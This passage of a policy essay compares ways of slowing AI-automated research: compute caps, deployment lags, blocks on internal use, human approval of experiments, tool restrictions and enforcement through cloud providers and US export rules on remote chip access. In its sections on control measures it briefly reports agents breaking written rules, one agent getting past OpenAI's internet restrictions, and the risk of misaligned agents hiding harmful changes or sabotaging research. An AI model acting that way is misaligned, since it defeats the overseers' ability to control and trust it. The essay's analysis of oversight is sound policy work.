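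Fist and colleagues aren't sure the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, partly because governments may regulate badly. So they want policies that do little damage if automated research turns out to be harmless, don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator likely to misuse its power. A 15% cap in January 2027 would fail the first test because companies would give up most of their capabilities research before anyone had shown it was dangerous.

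Waiting is risky because people may not agree on when a company has crossed the threshold, and AI Futures Project warns that by the time they do, AI systems may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since the company and Cotra disagreed about whether it had already crossed its own threshold for accelerated progress.

Incentives also need verification. If the government offered a tax credit for moving compute away from capabilities research, it would have to know how much compute the company used for that research before and after the move. The company could gain by overstating the first figure and understating the second, so the audit would have to be at least as good as one for a cap.

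Yet Fist and colleagues advise against laws that force companies to publish data on how far they have automated their research, and this data would probably include most of a compute disclosure. They prefer voluntary publication, with legal requirements limited mainly to risk management. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, takes a similar approach. Developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of the bill's duties that Fist and colleagues describe would require developers to report their compute shares. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would also place outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories. These evaluators could presumably check a company's compute shares if it chose to publish them.

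Fist and colleagues agree that preparation has to start now, because their plan would be impossible without it. They recommend faster work on verification technology for parties that don't trust each other. The logging part of Larsen and Dean's proposal fits this approach fairly well, because a company could keep the records for a year without cutting any research. If the company then passed the threshold, it would have a baseline for measuring the reallocation.

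## Compute caps compared with other limits on automated research

The log kept for a compute cap would also help enforce other limits on automated research. As Larsen and Dean point out, any proposal that slows AI development has to reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make the company use its inputs less efficiently. They give the example of avoiding "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text. A company that avoided it might get less capability from the same chips.

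A compute cap reduces the number of chips available for automated research. A deployment lag keeps the best agents out of research by allowing only models that are at least a set number of months old, and a freeze keeps newer models out for as long as it lasts. People can also insist on approving each experiment, or everything that goes into the next model. A company can also restrict its agents' tools and access. The ratings below are rough and assume that the company obeys the rule.

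| Control | How soon it slows progress | How long the effect lasts | What outsiders have to check | Useful work it blocks | If the AI is more capable than its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | At once | As long as the cap, as a delay | Total chips and the purpose of each job | Safety research that also improves capabilities | Chip counts still work, but labels get less reliable |
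| Deployment lag or freeze | Slowly, while new models are only slightly better | Grows as progress speeds up | Which model worked on each job | Research that needs the newest model | Keeps that AI out of research for a time |
| Approval of experiments | At once, if reviewers read the requests | Until reviewers stop reading closely | Whether reviewers understood what they approved | Quick, cheap tests | Weak |
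| Approval of the next model's contents | At the next training run | Length of the review, unless reviewers refuse | Whether reviewers saw everything | Little | Weak |
| Limits on tools and access | At once | Until someone lifts them or an agent gets round them | Settings deep inside the company | Most agent work, including safety research | Weak if the agent can break out |

### What a waiting period would delay

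*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for AI legislation. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the 14 days start when training ends and give people time to study the new model. Anthropic will still use the model for security and safety research during the wait, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

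Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long such rules would delay two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI R&D, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
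| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The 60–90 day estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. In both rows, the later milestone slips by about twice as much as the earlier one, so the delay grows over time. If the delay stayed proportional to the waiting period, a waiting period of about seven months would delay white-collar automation by a year. AI Futures Project had earlier suggested nine months.

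Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continued in the meantime, so a two-week wait on every new model would delay dangerous capabilities more than a single six-week wait before one training run.

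A freeze restricts research more than a lag does because the gap between the best model and the research agents keeps widening. In the Jones-style model with β at 1.01, a laboratory with frozen agents and a fixed number of chips would need about twice as long for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency as for the one before. Under a cap, progress would start more slowly, but each doubling would still take less time than the last. In practice, a freeze would slow research less than the model predicts, since a laboratory could learn to run its old models with less compute and so run more copies of them.

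In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed something close to a freeze for the leading laboratory. He argued that if a company says progress should slow and has the best model, it should prevent its own organisation from using that model for frontier AI research. Howard himself wants to open up recursive self-improvement, not slow it, and he objects to one company having the best research agents to itself. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* addresses the same imbalance with a different rule, which would require a company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival laboratories as well. This would reduce the reward for building the best agents first, but it would also give every laboratory access to them.

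### A quarter of the compute, or models six months old

Suppose two laboratories own the same chips. One does research only with models at least six months old but has no limit on compute. The other uses its newest models but is capped at a quarter of its former research compute.

In conditions like those of mid-2026, the capped laboratory is slower than the lagged one. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, Kwa's 2.83-fold uplift made overall progress 1.77 times as fast as without AI. Cutting compute to a quarter multiplies that by 0.25^0.45, or 0.54, which leaves the capped laboratory at 0.95 times the pace without AI. If the older models still double a researcher's output (an invented figure), the lagged laboratory runs at 2^0.55, or 1.46. With no AI help it would run at 1.0, so by this rule a laboratory in 2026 would have lost more speed by giving up three-quarters of its chips than by giving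 up all its research agents.

The comparison changes once agents do nearly all the cognitive labour. The capped laboratory's research effort then falls to a quarter, in proportion to its chips. The lagged laboratory keeps all its experiment compute, but its agents get less done per chip. Suppose agents' output per chip grows by a factor of x in six months. If research needed no experiments, the lagged laboratory would have 1/x of the labour and would be slower than the capped one whenever x was above 4.

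Experiments raise that threshold, because the lag doesn't touch them. The table uses the earlier CES example with 100 times the original labour.

| Role of experiments | The lag is slower if x is above | Equivalent doubling time for output per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | 4 | 3 months |
| Substitutes for labour (r = +0.2) | 8 | 2 months |
| Cobb-Douglas (r = 0) | 16 | 1.5 months |
| Complements to labour (r = −0.2) | 43 | 1.1 months |

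If output per chip grows with algorithmic efficiency, x is √3, or about 1.7, when efficiency triples each year, and 3 when it grows ninefold. At both rates, the capped laboratory is slower than the lagged one in every row. At 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, x is about 7, and the lagged laboratory is slower only if experiments hardly matter.

An intelligence explosion could push x much higher. In the Jones-style example, efficiency grows about 2.6-fold in the first six months and 4.9-fold in the next six, so a six-month lag would become more restrictive just as progress became most dangerous. The lag would itself delay this by slowing efficiency growth. It also limits the speed of the feedback loop. If each model must wait six months before helping to build its successor, there can be at most four such steps in two years, however many chips the laboratory owns.

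Counting output per chip may still understate the effect of the lag, since some research may be beyond an older model however many copies a laboratory runs. But a laboratory with unlimited compute can also make up part of the loss by using more tokens. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. If that describes the length of task a model can complete, a model six months behind manages tasks less than half as long. Going by AISI's cyber tests, about 3.6 times as many tokens would close the gap. A laboratory restricted only by the lag has enough compute for this, but one that also has a compute cap probably doesn't, which is a good reason to combine the two rules.

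### Caps and lags together

Lifland and Dean reached a similar view in a direct comparison of AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags, published on 24 November 2026. They rated caps as similar to lags or slightly better. In their view, caps slow progress immediately while lags provide more of the longer-term benefits, and they would use both.

The worked example gives one reason for this split. Taking away three-quarters of the chips slows research at any stage of automation, whereas a six-month lag has little effect until research agents improve a lot in six months. A waiting period that covers only new models, like Anthropic's, has no effect until the company finishes its next model.

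A lag also has a longer-term benefit that a cap doesn't provide. AI Futures Project notes that a lag postpones the point at which AI systems doing research could sabotage that research or align the next model to themselves instead of to people. A capped laboratory can use its newest and least understood model to develop its successor from the first day, though on fewer chips.

Barnett, in his study of past innovations, was sceptical about relying on compute caps alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more favourable to caps. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. But the model assumes there is no software-only explosion, the case in which a lag would be most valuable. It also models slower compute growth, whereas a share cap lets research compute grow as fast as before after an initial cut.

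Lifting a lag, like lifting a cap, could cause a burst of progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been. A company that ended a six-month lag would immediately get agents six months better, but would still have to do the research it had missed. Ending the lag and the cap at the same time would be the worst case, so a policy that combined them would need to relax them gradually.

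### Checking which model did the work

A lag looks easier to audit than a cap. The auditor needs to find out which model worked on a research job and when the company finished training it, but doesn't need to estimate what share of all compute went to capabilities research.

It is hard to decide what counts as a new model. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could release many small upgrades internally, none of them significant on its own. It could also train an old model on a new model's outputs, or have researchers read the new model's suggestions and type them in themselves. If safety work is exempt, an auditor still has to separate it from capabilities research, as it would under a compute cap.

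Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that anyone can check the voluntary version. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run start, and Anthropic decides for itself which work falls under the safety exemption. The blog still accepts that the company probably delayed something. Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

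Independent evaluators inside the company could watch for violations of either rule. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise to give them employee-like access no longer fully holds, partly because the laboratories want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who can't see a new model's training records can't tell when the model was trained.

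### Blocking a model from internal use

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued instead for blocking internal deployment. A block targets the risky model directly. The laboratory could keep using all its chips with models that people already understand, and the risky model would stay out of research until someone had reason to trust it. A lag, by contrast, ends on a fixed date even if nobody has learned anything reassuring about the model.

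Amodei wants governments to be able to block both training and internal use of a model if it poses an unacceptable risk, or if its safety and security haven't kept up with its capabilities. Lifland supports this power because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But he expects the judgements to be contested because risk assessment is in a poor state, and he prefers compute caps as the main way to slow down. The weakness of relying on blocks is that a company that persuades the regulator its model is safe may continue at full speed. A regulator can set a compute cap without first proving that a particular model is dangerous.

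Zvi has a related worry about the risk assessments and tests such decisions would depend on. He doesn't see how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game, or what would force a company to act on a bad result. These are strong objections to relying on blocking alone, but they matter less if a cap or a lag is already slowing research while the evaluators work.

Unlike a compute cap, a block on public release would not limit automated research inside a company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has held back the general release of new advanced models, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that delays could do harm, because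 a wide gap between public and internal models leaves society less able to understand and react to what is coming and concentrates the strongest capabilities in fewer hands.

### Human approval and restricted tools

Requiring reviewers to approve experiments has an advantage over a compute cap, because better algorithms loosen a cap but don't increase the number of requests reviewers can handle. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each request can handle 960 in an eight-hour day. However, agents can get around this limit by asking for more in each request, and the limit disappears once reviewers approve requests without checking them.

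Approving what goes into the next model is far less work, because only the methods and data that survive testing need review. At this stage, senior staff could refuse techniques such as neuralese, or data they couldn't trace. This would sacrifice little useful research, but it would also do little to slow research down, since experiments would continue during the review. The reviewers also have to understand what they are approving. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns of internal agents with misaligned goals and of rogue employees, and either could hide a harmful change among thousands of ordinary ones. If the agents are much more capable than the reviewers, the reviewers may have to rely on the agents' own explanations.

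Restrictions on tools and access can stop agents within minutes, and OpenAI used one in its September pause. They also stop a lot of useful work, because safety researchers' agents need to run code too. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require something narrower, tightly controlled computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Such controls have to be in software or hardware, because agents can break written instructions. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that broke the same rule twice, despite instructions written in capital letters.

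More capable agents will also be better at finding gaps in software controls, as one agent did when it got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. A compute cap still works when nobody understands the research, but agents and companies can evade it because it covers only the chips that someone is counting. An agent that can reach outside systems may find computing power there, and a company can rent it under another name.

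## Cloud providers as a point of control

Cloud providers already count the chips they rent out, because they bill for them by the hour. A regulator that didn't want to rely on a laboratory's own figures could ask the laboratory's cloud providers instead, and could order them to cut off the laboratory if it broke a compute cap. How well this would work depends on how many of its chips the laboratory rents.

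### Who owns the chips

OpenAI rented almost all of its chips in 2024. By the end of 2025 it had large contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, while Anthropic had contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 xAI began handing its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips, and Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own. A regulator relying on cloud providers would get only part of the information about OpenAI and Anthropic from each provider, and would have to rely on Google's own account of its activities. Announcements of these contracts mostly give sums of money or amounts of electricity, so outsiders can't tell how each laboratory divides its research among its suppliers.

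Chinese laboratories also differ in how they get their computing power. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says the same of Alibaba and adds that other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Rented overseas capacity makes up an estimated 23% of China's computing power in 2026, according to an Institute for Progress figure that the investment firm Natixis cites in a report covered by The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

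### What a provider can see

Natixis says 84% of South-east Asia's data centres use co-location, in which tenants put their own servers in someone else's building. The building's owner knows how much power each tenant uses but may not know which chips are in the servers, so it has less information than a provider that rents out its own servers.

| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
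|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payments | Who is responsible for the work | The customer may be a reseller or a shell company |
| Number and type of chips | The largest job the customer could run there | The customer may have more chips elsewhere |
| Length of the rental | Most chip-hours the customer could have used | Some chips may have been idle |
| Power | How hard the chips are working | Safety and capabilities research draw the same power |
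| Network traffic | Whether the chips share one job or answer separate requests | Research agents can look like customer service |

Suppose a laboratory rents 8,000 chips from a cloud provider. During a large training run, the chips exchange data at regular intervals and draw steady power for weeks. If the laboratory is running a chatbot, small groups of chips work independently and get busier when users are awake. Research agents also run on small groups of chips, at any hour. If the provider sees such groups busy all night, they could be running agents that are designing the next model or serving chatbot users in another time zone. To find out, the provider would have to read the laboratory's code or transcripts, which its contract with the laboratory and encryption normally prevent.

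Even the network record can be incomplete. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model. A provider watching its network for a large transfer from China would not have detected the data's arrival, though it would still have known that someone had rented about 300 servers.

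### Providers as intermediaries for regulators

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure the AI systems on their servers against theft, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues think providers could identify a job's type (such as large-scale training or inference) and measure its compute use without reading confidential data.

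A cloud provider can estimate the total computation in a training run mostly by multiplication. Suppose a customer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision, but chips in a large training run often achieve only about 40% of their maximum speed. The run then takes 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The provider knows the exact number of chips and the time, so it has to estimate only the percentage of maximum speed. If that were anywhere from 30% to 50%, the total would be between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^25 operations, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

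The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on companies that build, supply or use AI systems, so renting out chips doesn't by itself make a company responsible for what its customers train.

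Heim and colleagues focused on large training runs, which are the easiest jobs to recognise from outside. A research compute cap also has to cover experiments and agents. The most useful record a provider has for these is the total number of chips each laboratory rents. Auditors could use providers' invoices to compile much of the chip inventory they need to check a laboratory's own disclosures. They would still need access to the laboratory to sort the work by purpose.

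### Several providers, or none

A single provider also can't tell whether a laboratory is keeping to a share cap. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips from each of three providers and owns another 200,000 of equal speed. A 15% cap would let it use 75,000 of these 500,000 chips for capabilities research. One provider might see all 100,000 of its chips running capabilities research, which would break the cap, or none, because the research was running on the laboratory's own chips. To calculate the share, a regulator would have to combine reports from all three providers with the laboratory's report on the chips it owns.

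Research is easier to split among cloud providers than a final training run. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange data constantly, so spreading the run across distant data centres slows it down. Chips running separate experiments don't have to exchange data with each other. A laboratory could therefore rent 800 chips from a dozen companies, enough for a hundred agents with eight chips each, as in the Athanor campaign, without any of the companies noticing an unusually large customer.

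Chips that a laboratory owns are harder to oversee than chips it rents. The chip seller knows how many it shipped, and the electricity company knows how much power the building uses, but neither knows what the chips are doing. Google designs its own AI chips, so a regulator would have to get even the number of chips from Google or from the factory that made them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such a rule would cover owners as well as renters, but it would reveal only the size of their operations.

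### Refusing or ending service

A provider can refuse a customer, limit how many chips it may rent, or end its service, and software can carry out any of these decisions quickly. But the provider needs a legal or contractual reason, and it may not want to act. Natixis cites an estimate that an owner who bought a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips mostly with debt has to keep them rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If one laboratory used more than a fifth of an otherwise full cluster, the owner would lose money after cutting it off until it found another tenant. Tenants were fairly easy to find in 2026, when, according to 80,000 Hours, Amazon expected customer demand to exceed what it could supply that year and the next.

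Some providers also compete with their customers. Google sells computing power to Anthropic while building Gemini, and xAI supplies Anthropic while developing Grok. If such a provider had to report on its customer's research, its staff could learn when a rival was starting a large training run and how many chips it was using. Letting the provider suspend service on suspicion would be worse, since one false alarm could delay a competitor by weeks. The provider might also be lenient with a rival that was one of its largest customers. These risks would be smaller if providers sent raw usage records to a regulator and only the regulator could decide that a laboratory had broken the cap.

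### The rule of November 2026

The closest real test of control through cloud providers involves American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. US officials wanted to stop these companies from renting advanced chips they couldn't legally buy, and slowing automated research was not the original aim.

Since October 2023, American export rules have barred sales of advanced chips to third countries for entities headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that those rules didn't expressly mention renting, and data centres in neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand for rented chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS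 warned that supplying chips to a provider that would use them to train models for Chinese companies was a sign that the work might have military uses. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made screening for unauthorised remote users a condition of selling certain approved chips to buyers in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, went much further. It covers data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. Anyone exporting advanced chips to such a data centre now needs a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed there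 can also come under the rule if the operator starts using them to serve these customers. Operators that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will decide their requests case by case.

The licence requirement depends on identifying customers, so a chip seller has to find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives sellers a strong reason to demand records that a data centre might otherwise keep private.

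The rule's legal basis is less secure. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The bill had not become law by 18 November, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this attribution as a sign of disagreement within the government.

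### What fits under the threshold

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for 15,832 units, so a data centre crosses the threshold with 758 of them, or with 223 of the newer B300s. Access by all restricted customers at one site counts towards the same total.

This limit is tight for training a frontier model. A company with 757 H100s would need about 26 years to match the earlier GPT-4.5 example of 60,000 chips running for 120 days. But the same chips could run 23 research campaigns at once, each the size of Athanor's. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years they would do as much as about 6,800 chips do now.

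BIS also adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share computing resources and workloads, even if the link is only digital. A company that spread one large training run across ten sites would therefore come under the rule. The rule less clearly covers a company running unrelated experiments at ten separately owned sites. If BIS didn't treat those sites as linked, the company could use up to 7,570 H100s in total without crossing the threshold at any of them, though someone who compared the providers' ownership-check records might notice the pattern.

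The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country haven't been exported. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* list this among several loopholes. A government that wanted providers to enforce a research cap on the domestic computing of American laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic would need separate legal powers.

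Under one exemption, a data centre may serve a restricted company without a licence if the computing power is only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so someone has to check that the company doesn't also use the exempt cluster to train a language model. A provider could look for changes in power use and network traffic, but recommender systems also need training, so the provider might have to inspect the customer's software to be certain.

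### Spare chips in Asia

Data centres in Asia began looking for other customers before the licensing deadline. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, relies on Ronit Jain, the head of Liquid Compute, a New York company building an exchange for computing power. He said smaller cloud companies serving Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. He did not name the sellers or the buyers.

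Liquid Compute's index put the price of a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, a fall of 7%. Jain blamed the new supply, but also said prices had been falling during October, before the rule existed. There may well have been a local surplus, but the price fall is weak evidence of how large it was, and chips were still expensive compared with a year earlier, when the price was $4.55. Natixis estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. The figure would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

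Some of the disruption came from a separate part of the rule, which requires exporters to have licences to send advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil unless the buyer is American. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to the four Asian countries. One cloud executive complained that the 90 days were running and nobody knew how to apply for a licence. BIS issued guidance on 1 December.

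If American laboratories rent the chips that Chinese companies give up, the rule will change who does the research without reducing the total.

### Why Zhipu's model was late

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. One Reuters source said the delay so far was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

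The rule had been in force for a week by then, and existing providers still had almost three months to get licences, so it can hardly have been the main reason Zhipu missed a November date. It could still have caused some early disruption, since providers and customers began changing their plans at once. Moonshot, for example, reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Reuters' sources for the delays were anonymous, and neither Zhipu nor Moonshot had responded to its questions. The source who blamed distillation safeguards also said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, so the length of the delay is uncertain too.

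Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two causes have different effects. Losing access to other companies' models mainly affects post-training, so it can slow intermediate releases fairly soon. Losing rented chips mainly affects the large pretraining runs needed for flagship models, so the effect takes longer to appear. This fits the reported sequence at Zhipu, though the company also made progress another way. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three to four times as large.

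The possible effect on Moonshot is clearer because the company relies so heavily on rented compute. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a company's research slows to half its pace only when it loses about 79% of its compute. If chip-hours for pretraining limit how often a company can release models, losing half its compute would be enough to halve the pace. The 12-month estimate is therefore believable for a company with most of its chips abroad, but it applies to a complete loss of overseas compute, and BIS may grant some licences.

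Moonshot is also looking for substitutes. Reuters' sources say it has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe, where data centres with American chips come under the same rule, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use, although it denies that distillation explains the performance of its current model. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress estimated that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. If that is roughly right, effective safeguards against distillation would set back an average Chinese laboratory more than losing the 23% of computing power that China rents abroad.

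## Whether a cap would hold across rival firms and countries

A company that caps its own research compute falls behind rivals that don't, and it may even supply them with chips. A law could bind every laboratory in one country, but that country would face the same problem with other countries.

### One company acting alone

80,000 Hours (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a company that cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15% would progress about half as fast as before, so after a year it would be about six months behind a rival that started level.

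A company that pauses falls behind faster as agents take over the research. 80,000 Hours estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, it might do several months' worth in that time. OpenAI's safety framework has allowed for this competitive pressure since 2025, saying that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

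A company that falls behind can save some money by following the leaders. ChinaTalk notes that specialised datasets and training environments often become far cheaper a few months after the leading laboratories buy them, and a follower can copy methods that others have proved. It may also keep some of its best staff. In an essay that Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that competitors took more interest in those practices when candidates mentioned them. But these recruits joined a company at the frontier, and they might feel differently about one a year behind.

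The effect on rivals also depends on what the company does with its spare chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and cuts the share used for capabilities research from 66% to 15%, which frees 51,000. If it was renting the freed chips and ends the contracts, rivals who are short of compute will probably take them. If the rivals use two-thirds of these chips for capabilities research, the industry's compute for that research falls by only 17,000 chips, and the cautious company has slowed its own progress while helping its rivals advance.

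If the company keeps the chips and uses them to serve customers, its rivals don't get them. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the rental price in the Athanor study, 51,000 chips would rent for about $1.6 billion a year, and a company selling access to its own models would hope to earn more than that. This income is most secure at the start, when the company's models are still competitive. A rival that loses customers to the company could still move the chips that served them to research, but this was less likely in 2026, when there were more customers than the industry could serve.

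### What the companies have promised

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

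Meta did not join them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Fist and colleagues report that Nvidia led a letter in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A cap on a model's developer would not limit research that others do with downloaded copies. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist a fixed limit on the number of chips, because it would sell fewer of them, though it might sell just as many under a cap on the share that goes to research.

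On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Anthropic went somewhat further on 30 November, when Amodei announced a delay to its next pretraining run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. This removes human labour from capabilities research, though agents could replace some of it if they had the chips. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits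 on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

None of these promises limits how much compute a company may use for capabilities research. Anthropic's delay applies to a single training run, and OpenAI's proposal concerns what a finished system can do. Evaluators and auditors could help enforce a compute limit if one existed.

Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares and raising $81.3 billion. A listed company can evidently postpone one run, but its shareholders would be much more likely to oppose a cap that cut most of its research for years. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 AI industry employees wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools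 for a deliberate slowdown.

### Whether the United States can afford a cap

Under an American law, no US laboratory would lose customers to a faster US rival, but Chinese laboratories could continue at full speed. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could accept this under a cap on research compute that let companies keep deploying AI. His main reason is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers this lead, which he measures in years, more important than a lead of a few months in research.

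Extra compute makes research faster, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The US laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with about 29% of its own compute, or slowly extend its lead by using twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory.

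Parrack also thinks a slower pace might be less of a disadvantage than it seems. Fewer accidents might make up for some of the lost speed. Failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slowdown would also give laboratories time to protect their models and methods from spies. He calls the American lead illusory as long as China could steal most of it overnight.

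Even if Chinese and American models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. With China's total compute set at 1 and the United States' at 9, the calculation is (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. If four competing American laboratories each matched China's research compute, instead of the country matching it only once, the ratio would be 14, still a large advantage.

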